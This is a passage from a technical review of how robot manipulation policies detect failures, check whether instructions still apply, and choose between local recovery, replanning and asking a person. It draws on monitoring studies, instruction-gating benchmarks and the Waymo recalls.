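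The second row shows why the robot checks more than the next action's preconditions. It can grasp a ball while the drawer is shut, so if it checked only the preconditions for grasping, it would pick the ball up and arrive at the drawer with a full gripper, which is the one case above that the plan can't handle. Checking the whole list, it would notice the closed drawer while its gripper was still empty and go back to the first step.

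Nilsson (1985), in *Triangle Tables*, returned to the format and proposed a general robot-programming language based on it, with several actions running at once. However, the method checks only the conditions someone has listed. A drawer already full of cutlery satisfies every row of the table, because nobody wrote down that the drawer needs room for a ball. The table also has no condition for whether the user still wants the ball put away.

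### Reading the facts from a camera

A robot arm in a kitchen has to estimate facts such as "drawer open" from images, and it will sometimes get them wrong. If a model classified each fact correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all three facts in the "grasp ball" row right in about 86% of checks (0.95³). Some facts also can't be confirmed by camera once the scene changes, such as the ball's location after the last step of the plan leaves it inside a closed drawer. STRIPS avoids this problem by keeping a fact in its model until some action makes it false, but a policy that receives only the current image has no such record.

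Several earlier systems tracked facts of this kind with a combination of vision, touch and joint sensors to catch failed manipulations, as *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) notes. The paper's own monitor, Sentinel, gives a VLM a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The VLM reasons in text about what the robot is doing, without a list of facts to check, and then returns "ok" or "failure".

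In 2024, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is 280 control steps of 50 milliseconds each. Agia and colleagues therefore reserved the VLM for failures that could wait, such as an arm that stalls or smoothly puts an object in the wrong place, and used a faster test for erratic movement. The faster test compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks, much like the plan-disagreement score that Seligmann and colleagues used two years later, but it samples a batch of chunks each time and compares the two batches. If a policy is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, two single plans would disagree half the time even though nothing is wrong, but two large batches would both be split evenly between left and right, so the distance between them would be close to zero.

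Sentinel adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from successful runs. A running total can reveal slight but constant jitter. But the total never decreases, so a robot that drops the ball, picks it up and finishes the job will end closer to the threshold than one that succeeded the first time.

Agia and colleagues tested both parts of Sentinel, the consistency test and the VLM, on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. Across familiar and unfamiliar boxes, the consistency test caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 6% of successes. The VLM caught 77% of failures and wrongly flagged 9% of successes when given video, but it classified every run as a failure when given a single image. On this task, the consistency test alone was more accurate than the full system (96% against 91%), because the VLM added false alarms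 and the consistency test had left few failures for it to catch.

The VLM was much more useful when the researchers chose conditions that made policies fail smoothly. The consistency test alone then caught 44% of failures. Adding the VLM raised this to 93%, but also increased the false-alarm rate by 7%. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and flagged one of ten successes. The trials were few, but the results support using both tests.

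Later work has mostly reduced the computation these signals need. The plan-disagreement score needs one chunk per prediction instead of a batch, and the Progress Probe needs no VLM. Newer VLMs still did little better than chance on the wrong-compartment fault in LIBERO-Anomaly-10. A VLM's reasoning might mention that the drawer has closed, but a verdict of "failure" alone, like an anomaly score, doesn't identify which precondition failed.

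### What policies do with an instruction they can't carry out

A separate check would matter less if policies stopped by themselves when an instruction made no sense. Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, tested whether they do by changing only the instruction and keeping the scene and the robot's position fixed. They made 1,800 invalid instructions from 600 LIBERO scenes. A third were blank, a third named an impossible target and a third told the robot not to do the task. They gave each one to OpenVLA and compared its predicted action with the one it had predicted for the original, valid instruction.

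Jin and colleagues compared the two actions by dividing each of the seven components of their difference by that component's usual spread, then taking the length of the resulting vector. To learn how large a difference was meaningful, they also reworded valid instructions without changing their meaning, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the differences this produced. If an invalid instruction changed the action by less than the threshold, they counted the case as *blind execution*.

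OpenVLA executed blindly in 92.7% of cases, meaning that its predicted movement changed by no more than the threshold. The movement changed by more than that in the other 7.3%, but these were not refusals, because the policy always outputs some movement. Harmless rewordings also exceeded the threshold 5% of the time, so an instruction not to touch the bowl affected OpenVLA's next movement about as much as a change of phrasing. The measure covers only one predicted action, so it doesn't show that the arm would have completed the forbidden task.

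When Jin and colleagues changed the target instead (from the black bowl to the ramekin, for example), the action changed by more than the threshold in only 6.8% of cases. OpenVLA does seem to register the words at some level. In a related test that identified targets by their position, a linear probe could read the new target from the policy's activations, although this information had little effect on the output. Octo, another open policy, changed its action in 42.7% of target swaps, but it still executed 70.2% of 800 prohibited commands blindly.

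OpenVLA and Octo date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current policies. Hsieh and colleagues (2025), whom Jin and colleagues cite, trained VLAs specifically to reject impossible instructions, but the STAGE tests did not include such a model. There is some evidence that newer policies have the same weakness. In the blue-ball trial, π0 carried on after the drawer closed, and Kadam and Parsa reported that instructions had little influence on many of the models they reviewed. The closed drawer is a different test from STAGE, though, because the image changes while the words stay the same, and a policy that ignores words might still respond to the image.

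People find it easy to say whether an instruction can be carried out. Three annotators, who had not worked on the study, judged 300 items and agreed on this question 96.4% of the time. Much of that agreement could be luck if most items have the same answer, so researchers often report *Fleiss' kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.825 for whether the robot could carry out the instruction. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 79% agreement, and the annotators closed most of the gap between that and 100%. They agreed much less on which step the robot should take first (kappa 0.524). Engineers can therefore collect reliable labels more easily for "can the robot do this?" than for "what should it do instead?"

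### Putting a gate in front of the policy

A separate model can use this information to block the policy's actions. Jin and colleagues built a gate called VISA that does this with Qwen2.5-VL, an open VLM. The VLM fills in a short form that names the target and records whether it exists, which actions the instruction allows or blocks, what should happen next and why. A rule then either passes the policy's action to the robot or withholds it. They compared VISA with asking the same VLM for a yes or no, first on the 1,800 templated instructions and then on 300 less predictable ones, such as indirect prohibitions and conflicting demands.

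| Gate | Templated invalid instructions stopped | Less predictable ones stopped | Valid instructions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 40.7% | 87.0% | 98.2% |
| VISA | 97.2% | 78.0% | 94.0% |

The form helped a great deal with the templates but did worse than the plain question on the harder set. There, VISA stopped only about half of the ambiguous and self-contradictory instructions, which are the ones most likely to need a person. A hybrid gate stopped all 300 and passed 92.2% of valid instructions.

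The gate also refuses some valid instructions, and how often depends on the type of command. VISA passed all the ordinary commands about spatial relations but only 72.7% of those about drawers and cabinets. If that rate carried over to the blue ball, the gate would refuse the instruction more than a quarter of the time even with the drawer open. The pass rate also depended heavily on the wording of the VLM's prompt. The gate passed 13.3% of valid instructions with the first version and reached 94.0% only after the researchers wrote a prompt for this kind of task. A kitchen robot would probably need a prompt written for its own tasks.

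A larger share of refusals will be mistaken when invalid instructions are rarer, as with a monitor's false alarms. If 10 instructions in 1,000 were invalid, a gate with VISA's performance on the harder set would stop about eight of them and 59 valid ones.

A strict check may wrongly reject short instructions most often. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) took detailed household instructions and removed words that a person wouldn't need, changing "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread", for example. Human checkers confirmed that each of the 1,303 shortened versions still meant the same task and that a robot could still carry it out. Across six VLM-based agents, the shortened versions lowered the success rate by 19.65% and raised the rate of empty plans by 54.10%, both relative to the full versions. An empty plan looks like a refusal, even though the robot could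 have done all of these tasks. A user who says "put the ball away" has given a valid instruction, but a check tested only on impossible requests could block it without anyone noticing during development.

### A swapped target and a shifted one

Precondition lists and VLM prompts require someone to decide in advance which facts matter. A robot can instead remember what its actions led to and notice when the results change. In *GLOVE*, Yin and Du (2026) built a module that does this for agents with a memory of past attempts.

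Each memory in GLOVE records a state, an action and the outcome. When the agent repeats an action in a matching state, GLOVE looks up how often the new outcome followed in the past. An outcome rarer than a set threshold counts as a surprise. After several surprises in a row, the agent repeats the action to see what happens now, and the fresh outcomes replace the old memories. Requiring several surprises keeps one odd observation from erasing a memory that is still good.

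Yin and Du tested this on a small wheeled robot that had to find a blue block in a cardboard maze. The maze had irregular walls, and between runs obstacles appeared on the path and the block shifted slightly. After the robot had learned where the block was, they swapped it with a green one. A robot with a fixed memory kept returning to the old location and failed. The robot with GLOVE replaced the outdated location in its memory and found the blue block again. It also handled the small shifts.

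"Find the blue block" was still a valid instruction after the swap. Only the subtask derived from memory, to go to a particular place, no longer fit the scene. After a small shift, even that subtask still works, because driving to roughly the same place brings the robot to the block. To tolerate small shifts but detect swaps, an engineer has to choose how closely two states or outcomes must match. If the match is too strict, every nudge counts as a change, and if it is too loose, the robot could miss a real swap between neighbouring blocks.

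Repeating an action is also a costly way to learn. For an action with K possible outcomes, Yin and Du show that the number of repetitions α is enough if

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where ε is the allowed total error in the estimated probabilities and δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it. With two outcomes, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 220 repetitions. Nobody will let an arm try a drawer 220 times. If the outcome is always the same, a single repetition is enough, and whether a drawer is shut is close to that case.

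When an action can't be repeated safely even once, GLOVE stops using the suspect memory and waits until the agent happens to meet the same situation again. In a simulated grid world, waiting delayed recovery from episode 26 to episode 32 after the first change, and from 45 to 54 after the second.

In the same grid world, one move became dangerous and later became safe again. An agent with a simpler kind of memory, which always kept the latest outcome, remembered the danger and didn't try the move once in 381 actions, so it never discovered that the danger had passed. A household robot that remembers a drawer as locked could similarly fail to discover that it has been unlocked, unless something prompts it to check again.

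### When a road rule stops applying

Driverless cars have had this problem on public roads. On 19 November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one recall concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and the other concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. In these incidents, either the planned route was no longer valid because a lane had closed, or the traffic light no longer applied because an officer was overriding it.

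AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news item based on the filings, says the recall covered 4,488 vehicles. It reports eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. California had already barred the cars from its freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get around a Highway Patrol car during a traffic break.

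In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold everyone back while crews clear the road ahead. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a driver who has never seen a traffic break will usually still slow down and stay behind the police car. The lane markings and speed limit haven't changed, and only the officer's driving shows that they no longer apply.

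The recall over hand signals followed a crash on 8 May. According to AutoSpies, an officer waved a robotaxi to a stop, but cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A crash report filed with NHTSA (2026), probably about the same event, describes a collision in Austin in May involving a Waymo car moving at 8 miles per hour, at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The report lists no injuries.

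The car had read the officer's signal correctly and then lost it. A check that compares the current view with the next movement would find an empty intersection with no officer and let the car go. But the order to stop was still in force, because the officer had not cancelled it. STRIPS would have handled this part well, because its model would keep "an officer has stopped me" true until some event made it false, which a passing truck would not do.

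Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November. It had no fix yet for closed lanes and had halted freeway trips across the country. An earlier update gives some reason to wait for evidence before trusting the hand-signal update or a future fix for closed lanes. NHTSA is also investigating whether that earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and most of those violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

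Recognising a changed scene may not be enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 2 July, covers an earlier recall of Waymo cars that drove into freeway construction zones at speed. It says the car might fail to recognise the zone, or its software might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better perception would help with the first cause but not necessarily with the second, because the car could recognise the zone and still enter it. Jin and colleagues found a simple version of this second problem in their tests. OpenVLA's rate of blind execution stayed at 92.7% when VISA's checker judged the instructions but could not withhold the action.

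## Deciding between local recovery, replanning and a person

After a monitor stops the arm, the robot can back up and try again, pass the problem to a planner or wait for a person. A monitor may detect repeated failed grasps as they happen, but *Body and Soul* (2026) points out that the alarm alone does not specify how to recover.

The same paper estimates that 43% of a robot's failures came from wrong decisions. The robot went for the wrong target in 24% of failures and lost track of the order of steps or its own progress in 19%. Physical execution went wrong in 53%, and in most of the rest the robot ran out of time while still making progress. Trying again could fix many of the physical failures, but a robot that has chosen the wrong target may well choose it again. None of these categories covers an instruction that stops applying halfway through, so the figures don't show how often a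 kitchen robot would need a new plan.

### Recovering first and escalating if that fails

Zhou and colleagues write that when RC-NF raises an alarm, a high-level system in principle decides whether the condition is state-level or task-level, but in practice the robot first tries a light state-level recovery and escalates to replanning if required. The recovery is a *homing procedure*, which moves the arm back towards its starting position until the anomaly score falls below the threshold. The policy π0 then takes over again.

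This approach needs no classifier, because the result of the recovery helps to sort the cases. If the ball is on the table and the arm returns to its usual starting area, the scene looks much like the start of a demonstration and the score should fall. If the drawer is closed, moving the arm back doesn't open it. RC-NF also tracks the drawer's outline, so the score could well stay high, and a high score after homing would be a natural cue to escalate. Zhou and colleagues don't specify the cue they used or how long the homing may last.

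They tested both kinds of trouble on a Franka Research 3 arm, with one camera on the wrist and another beside the robot. In the ball trial, the score rose once the ball was on the table, and the arm began homing. The ball then rolled behind the gripper, which set off a second alarm, and the arm adjusted its path towards the ball's new position. When the score returned to normal, π0 resumed the task. Without the monitor, π0 closed the empty gripper after the ball rolled away, then lifted it.

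When the drawer closed in the drawer trial, the robot paused and went straight to the high-level controller, which could be a person or a language-model planner, instead of trying local recovery first as the recovery-first rule requires. The two trials show that the robot can carry out either response after an RC-NF alarm, but not that trying recovery first would have led to the right response for the drawer.

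The response was homing for the ball and replanning for the drawer, but the paper describes no classifier that could have made that choice. It also doesn't report the number of trials, the success rate or how often an alarm led to the right response. The caption calls the ball events task-level, which would matter less if there were a record of the router's decisions to compare it with.

*GTI* (2026) adds a step after the rollback. When an anomaly persists, the robot rolls back and keeps its current subtask, but it takes a new image and works out again which phase of the task it has reached before the policy resumes. A robot that had backed away from a closed drawer could then notice that the drawer was closed before trying again. A planner also updates the subtask at fixed intervals.

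### What a wrong guess costs

Whether to try recovery first depends on how often the instruction no longer applies and how much harm a mistaken recovery attempt does. The following calculation is illustrative and doesn't use numbers from a real robot. Let p be the probability that the instruction is invalid when an alarm goes off, and s the probability that local recovery works if the instruction is valid. Let r be the loss from a recovery attempt, R the loss from replanning, and h the extra loss from attempting recovery under an invalid instruction. Assume that recovery never works when the instruction is invalid and that replanning always works.

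A robot that tries recovery first pays r every time. If the instruction is invalid, it also pays h and then R. If the instruction is valid but the recovery fails, it also pays R. The average cost is

r + p(h + R) + (1 − p)(1 − s)R

Replanning immediately costs R, so recovery first is cheaper when

p < (sR − r) / (sR + h)

Suppose r = 10, R = 30 and h = 20, all in seconds of delay, with any damage converted into seconds, and s = 0.8. The limit is then 14/44, or 0.32. If a mistaken recovery could knock over a glass and add four minutes of cleaning (h = 240), the limit falls to 14/264, or 0.05. The robot should then replan immediately unless at least 95% of its alarms occur under valid instructions.

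The limit also depends heavily on how well the recovery works:

| Chance that recovery works (s) | Limit on p when h = 20 | Limit on p when h = 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| One third or less | Never try recovery first | Never try recovery first |

The last row follows because a 10-second attempt isn't worth making if it saves 30 seconds at most one time in three. In practice, s may be low. *Body and Soul* cites work on a policy called MemoryVLA in which failures could be predicted early, but none of four interventions reliably improved success. *Body and Soul* also identified recovery as the bottleneck in its own analysis of what followed an alert.

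A failed recovery makes it more likely that the instruction is invalid. Suppose the probability of an invalid instruction, p, is 0.2 before the first attempt, so that 20 of every 100 alarms involve one. Recovery fails in all 20 and in 16 of the other 80. After one failure, p is therefore 20/36, or 0.56. This is above both limits in the table's first row, so the robot should replan instead of trying again.

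If p starts at 0.05, one failure raises it only to 5/24, or 0.21. With h = 20, a second attempt is still worthwhile, but a second failure raises p to 0.57. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. A ball that slipped because it is wet will probably slip again. If the chance of success drops to 0.4 on the second attempt, the limit drops to 0.06 and the robot should replan after a single failure.

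It is therefore reasonable to allow only a small number of attempts, and some systems already set a limit. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes systems that stop after using up a fixed budget, hand the task to a person or retry only under specific conditions. One of them, LabVLA, allows a single retry while preparing a laboratory workflow, before a person reviews the result.

From the same figures, we can calculate how long a robot could spend checking whether the instruction is valid before it acts. With p = 0.2, s = 0.8 and h = 20, trying recovery first averages 24.8 seconds. A perfect check would reduce that to 18.8 seconds, not counting the check itself, so it could take up to six seconds without increasing the average. With h = 240, replanning every time is the better of the two simple approaches and averages 30 seconds, so a perfect check could take about 11. The VLM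 that Agia and colleagues used in 2024 took 14 seconds to respond, which would be too slow in either case even if it never made a mistake. A check that takes a fraction of a second could make some mistakes and still reduce the average time.

### Sorting alarms before responding

The quickest checks use sensors the robot already has. *ANCHOR* (2026), a system for mobile robots in homes, sorts failures by their effect on the state of the task. An empty grasp, a slip or a missed placement is a manipulation-level failure. The robot detects it from signals such as a sudden drop in the gripper's motor current, then looks again and realigns the arm without driving anywhere. A larger change, such as an object that has moved out of the workspace, calls for task-level recovery. However, the motor current could drop in the same way whether an object slipped or a person pulled it from the gripper.

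*LexiconVLA* (2026) uses explicit rules to choose between moving to the next subtask, continuing, retrying and replanning. If the robot can still complete the current subtask but hasn't finished the movement, it continues. If the environment has changed in a way that invalidates the plan, it replans. The system makes this choice after events such as the gripper opening or closing, or a subtask taking longer than four key steps. During the final subtask, however, it does so only after prolonged execution or inactivity. If that subtask is to place the ball, the robot wouldn't consider the closed drawer until the arm had spent too long on the movement or stopped.

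In *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026), a VLM assesses whether the current subtask has entered an out-of-domain, blocked, failed or visually invalid state. "Blocked" describes the closed drawer well, but it could also apply to a fallen ball, because the VLM assesses the condition against the subtask rather than the whole task. A router would still have to check the user's original request before deciding the instruction was invalid.

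*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more detailed classifier called VLA-TuG. It reads a VLA's activations and outputs a failure score and one of ten failure modes, such as grasping failure, wrong object, wrong destination, knocking an object away or getting stuck. Gemini used video to label the mode and time of each failure in the training data. For failed runs, the classifier trains only on the part before the mistake becomes apparent, so that its alarms can come early enough to prevent the failure.

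In one demonstration, VLA-TuG raised an alarm before a robot put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a drainer. A correction nudged the gripper towards the correct compartment, and the run succeeded. Podolinsky and colleagues presented this as an illustration and didn't measure how often such corrections work.

They did measure how often the predicted mode was right. They merged rare modes, which seems to have left seven classes in simulation and five on the real arm, and averaged accuracy over the classes so that common failures didn't dominate. The results on tasks that were new to the classifier were:

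| Test | Right mode ranked first | Random guess | Right mode in top three | Three random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new task | 25.5% | 14.3% | 59.9% | 42.9% |
| Simulation, new combination of familiar elements | 22.6% | 14.3% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| Simulation, new skill | 20.3% | 14.3% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| Real arm, new task | 21.7% | 20.0% | 70.4% | 60.0% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 44% in top-three accuracy is the relative difference between 56.3% and the 39.0% achieved by always naming the most common failure modes. That baseline is worse than random guessing. On new tasks, the first choice was wrong at least 74% of the time, so a robot that relied on it alone to choose a recovery would usually prepare for the wrong failure.

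Podolinsky and colleagues suggest that the robot instead respond to the riskiest of the three most likely modes, by stopping, retrying or handing over to a person. This is safer, but three of the seven modes will often include a risky one, so the robot might stop or call for help much more often than it needs to.

VLA-TuG also has no category for an instruction that no longer applies. The closest category, failure to open or close the right container, describes a mistake by the policy. If a person shuts the drawer, none of the specific categories would be correct.

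Its alarm threshold has a stronger guarantee than the conformal thresholds described earlier, which limit only false alarms. The engineer sets a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum share β of failures to catch before they happen. The calibration then searches for thresholds that meet both targets with at least 90% confidence. If it finds none, it returns nothing, and the engineer learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

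With α at 15%, calibration found a threshold in seven of 14 runs on unseen tasks. The false-alarm bound held in six of those seven runs, or 86%. The early-detection bound held in five, although it required the monitor to catch only 15% of failures. The abstract gives "up to 86%" for the bounds on both missed and false alarms, but that figure applies only to the false-alarm bound and excludes runs without a threshold. Across all the targets tested, the false-alarm bound held in 40% to 86% of runs with a threshold, and the early-detection bound in 57% to 90%. With α at 10%, calibration found no threshold in any run.

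Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate a minimum probability that an alarm is correct. If a share π of all runs fail, it is

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

When α and β are both 15%, they cancel and the formula gives π, which was about 58% in these tests. The engineer then learns no more from an alarm with that guarantee than from the overall failure rate. With α at 20% and β at 35%, the minimum rises to 71%.

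VLA-Scope classifies the change in the scene rather than the failure. Zhu and colleagues trained it on the seven kinds of change described earlier, and it correctly classified 91% of altered scenes from tasks it hadn't seen. The kind of change sometimes suggests a response. For example, replanning the subtasks probably wouldn't help after a camera shift, but it might be worth asking the user about an unfamiliar instruction.

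VLA-Scope first uses a separate classifier to detect whether the scene has changed. The classifier detected every camera change but only 61% of layout changes, the kind most like a displaced object. VLA-Scope made no failure prediction for the altered scenes that the classifier missed, which left out 216 of the 1,400 runs, including 45 that failed. It also makes both decisions from the first image and the original instruction and never updates them, so if the drawer closes halfway through the task, the label still describes the scene before it closed.

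Knowing the kind of change improved failure prediction only a little. After 60 actions, the AUC was 0.776 using the robot's actions alone and 0.791 with the kind of change added. Adding internal features the policy produced during the run raised it to 0.850. For failure prediction, at least, data from the run helped more than the label from its first frame.

### Letting a calibrated set of options decide

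A router can choose a response without identifying the fault if it can predict what each response would lead to. *ForkCast* (2026) does this for a fixed VLA, using predicted futures at the end of each action chunk to choose between continuing and one of several predefined repairs. For example, a different camera view may help if something hides the target, and the arm may need a correction if the object has moved.

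Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, use predicted outcomes to decide when to involve a person. Their method, Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering (UPS), works as follows:

1. The policy proposes ten different action sequences.
2. A world model, a network that predicts future images from actions, predicts where each sequence would lead.
3. A VLM describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot puts the cup in the left bin", and the system groups identical outcomes.
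4. A second VLM assigns a probability to each outcome according to how well it fits the instruction. It also assigns one to "none of the above".
5. Every option whose probability reaches a calibrated cut-off goes into a set.

If the set contains a single action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question, adds the answer to the instruction and repeats the check. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take control and correct the movement, and the correction becomes training data.

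For example, suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the robot has to put a cup in one of two bins, the left one for clean cups and the right one for dirty cups. These probabilities are invented:

| Instruction and proposed actions | Left bin | Right bin | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put it in the dirty bin"; some actions reach each bin | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Act |
| "Put it in a bin"; some actions reach each bin | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | Ask |
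| "Put it in the dirty bin"; every action reaches the left bin | 0.10 | Not available | 0.90 | Request correction |

To set the cut-off, Yuan and colleagues collected 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, and marked every acceptable option. Each pair's score is one minus the lowest probability that the VLM gave to any acceptable option at any decision point. They used conformal calibration with a target of 85%, which puts the cut-off at the 69th lowest score. Because the score uses the lowest probability, the set should contain all the acceptable options, whereas KnowNo, an earlier method, requires only one. If both bins are acceptable but only one is in the set, the robot acts on a guess about what the user wants.

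The VLM was too confident when all the proposed actions led to the same result. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, and all ten proposed actions put it in the right-hand hole. A VLM that picks the best option chooses the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the VLM list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and evaluate the options under each one. If it estimates a 30% chance that the user is left-handed, "none of the above" gets a probability of about 0.3. With the cut-off in the example, both options would enter the set and the robot would ask.

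Yuan and colleagues tested 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions on the real cup task. With the ambiguous instructions, UPS succeeded in 13 trials, correctly asked for help in five and took a wrong action in two. An earlier method without calibration succeeded in ten and took a wrong action in eight. After further training on the corrections, UPS succeeded in 16 trials, but it no longer requested any physical help and took a wrong action in four. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a router needs testing again whenever its policy changes, even if it has been recalibrated, as this one had.

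They also compared how much work each method required from people. The intervention rate below is the share of a run's steps in which a person intervened:

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup in a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Inserting a block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulation) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

With HG-DAgger, a person watches every run and takes over whenever it seems necessary. With EnsembleDAgger, the robot requests help when several versions of the policy disagree about the next action. UPS required the least intervention on all three tasks, but the measure counts a question to the user as a single step, however long the user takes to answer. On the block task, UPS's small advantage over HG-DAgger could disappear if questions were counted more realistically. The measure also leaves out the time HG-DAgger's supervisor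 spends watching, and including it would favour UPS.

UPS deals with ambiguous instructions and policies that can't do a task, neither of which is quite the same as a change in the scene. Suppose the drawer closes and the world model correctly predicts that all ten action sequences will push the ball against its front. The set would contain only "none of the above", so the robot would ask a person to correct the arm, even though a planner could have added a step to open the drawer. The world model might also predict wrongly if it had never seen the drawer closed. Yuan and colleagues assume that the predictions and descriptions are accurate, and name this as a limitation.

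An engineer could add "open the drawer first" to the set of options. The calibration cases would then have to include closed drawers, some that the robot may reopen and some that it should leave alone.

### Choosing between a planner and a person

*Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026), a method for language-model agents, separates two decisions that such agents often combine: whether the current goal is still relevant and feasible, and how to change the plan when execution fails. A robot's planner can decide how to change the plan and can often judge from images whether the goal is feasible, but whether the goal is still relevant depends on the user.

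*Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) keeps the goal fixed. When the robot discovers something new, the planner can propose corrective actions or reply that none are necessary, and the system checks the preconditions of any proposed action before the robot carries it out. Sending a harmless change to this planner therefore wastes little more than the planner's response time. But because the goal is fixed, the planner can't revise it if, for example, the user no longer wants the ball in the drawer.

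This suggests a rule for choosing between them, although it is a piece of reasoning and not a tested method. A planner may restore a missing precondition by itself if the user still wants the goal and the necessary steps are both permitted and safe. A person should decide if there is real doubt about the goal, the permission or the safety. For the blue ball, the rule gives these results:

| Event | Is the goal still wanted? | Are the steps permitted and safe? | Who decides |
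|---|---|---|---|
| The arm bumps the drawer and it slides shut | Almost certainly | Yes | Planner |
| A person pushes the drawer shut | Unclear | Reopening it may be unwelcome | Person |
| The drawer is locked | Probably | Unlocking it may not be permitted | Person |
| The ball rolls behind a wine glass | Yes | Moving the glass may break it | Person |
| A person takes the ball from the gripper | Unclear | Reaching towards a hand is unsafe | Person |

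A planner that receives only one image, taken after the alarm, would treat the first two events alike. The system therefore needs to keep the last few seconds of video and check whether a person's hand or the robot's arm moved the drawer.

A robot that asks about every doubt would soon become annoying. Let u be the probability that the user no longer wants the goal, w the user's time lost if the robot wrongly carries on, and q the user's time taken by a question. If the answer settles the matter, asking takes less of the user's time on average when u > q/w. Suppose a question takes 15 seconds. If wrongly reopening the drawer wastes 30 seconds, because the user only has to take the ball out again, the robot should ask when u is above 0.5. If the mistake wastes 240 seconds, it should ask when u is above about 0.06. Users can also settle some questions in advance, for example by allowing the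 robot to open drawers but not to move glasses. If there is an immediate hazard, the robot must stop before considering any of this.

In *Recova* (2026), the robot requests help only when no suitable recovery succeeds. The person's demonstration then trains the robot to handle similar failures with less help. Trying recovery first makes sense when the robot lacks a skill and a failed attempt does little harm. It doesn't work when the goal is in doubt, because the recovery may succeed at something the user didn't want, and the robot would then have no reason to ask. For example, if the user shut the drawer to keep the ball out, the robot could open it and put the ball inside without asking.

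## How local recovery brings the robot back to a familiar state

Local recovery keeps the same instruction but moves the arm, and sometimes the object, so that the policy can try again from a state more like its training data. Letting the policy continue without this helps much less. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, doubled the time limit on LIBERO-Long, a set of longer simulated tasks, and the success rates of three VLAs rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

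Robots use six main recovery behaviours:

| Behaviour | What starts it | What the robot does | When the policy resumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | An alarm, or something crossing the scene | Holds its position | The score falls or the way is clear | The obstacle stays |
| Homing | An anomaly score above the threshold | Moves towards a standard pose | The score falls below the threshold | The scene is still unfamiliar from that pose |
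| Rollback | An alarm or a failed stage | Returns to an earlier state of the same run | The arm reaches that state, or the predicted risk falls | Objects don't return with the arm |
| Retry | A check shows that a subtask is incomplete | Repeats the subtask | At once | The cause of the failure is still there |
| Learned correction | A deviation the system recognises | Performs a correction learned from similar failures | The correction reaches its target | The failure is unlike those in training |
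| Staging | The policy has failed, or would start from a poor position | Moves the arm to a pose where the policy works well | The arm reaches that pose | The planner picks a bad pose or the wrong object |

### Pausing and homing

A pause suits a disturbance that will clear by itself, such as a hand passing between the camera and the ball. When the robot resumes, it should discard the rest of its action chunk, because those actions came from an image taken before the pause. A closed drawer won't open by itself, so a pause also needs a time limit, after which the robot tries something else or calls for help. Pausing can also do harm, as when an arm freezes while pouring water and the water keeps flowing.

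Homing, which Zhou and colleagues used in the ball trial, moves the arm back towards its starting pose. Demonstrations usually begin with the gripper empty, so homing suits a robot that has dropped the ball. If the robot is still holding the ball, homing brings it towards the starting pose with a full gripper, a combination few demonstrations contain, and undoes its progress towards the drawer.

Zhou and colleagues describe a single threshold for both starting and ending homing. If this threshold were 10 and the score drifted between 9.8 and 10.2, control would pass back and forth between the homing routine and the policy. A second, lower threshold for ending homing avoids this. For example, homing could start when the score rises above 10 and end only when it falls below 7.

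### Retracing the arm's path

Rollback returns the robot to an earlier state of the same run, so it can preserve more progress than homing. Landeg and Tambe built a simple version, Backtrack, for policies with frozen weights. Each time the policy produces an action chunk, a probe estimates the probability that the run will fail. If the estimate exceeds a threshold (between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the policy), Backtrack pauses the policy and replays the arm's recent movements in reverse. In one variant, the retreat lasts a fixed number of steps. In the other, it ends when the estimate drops below a lower threshold, subject to a minimum and maximum length.

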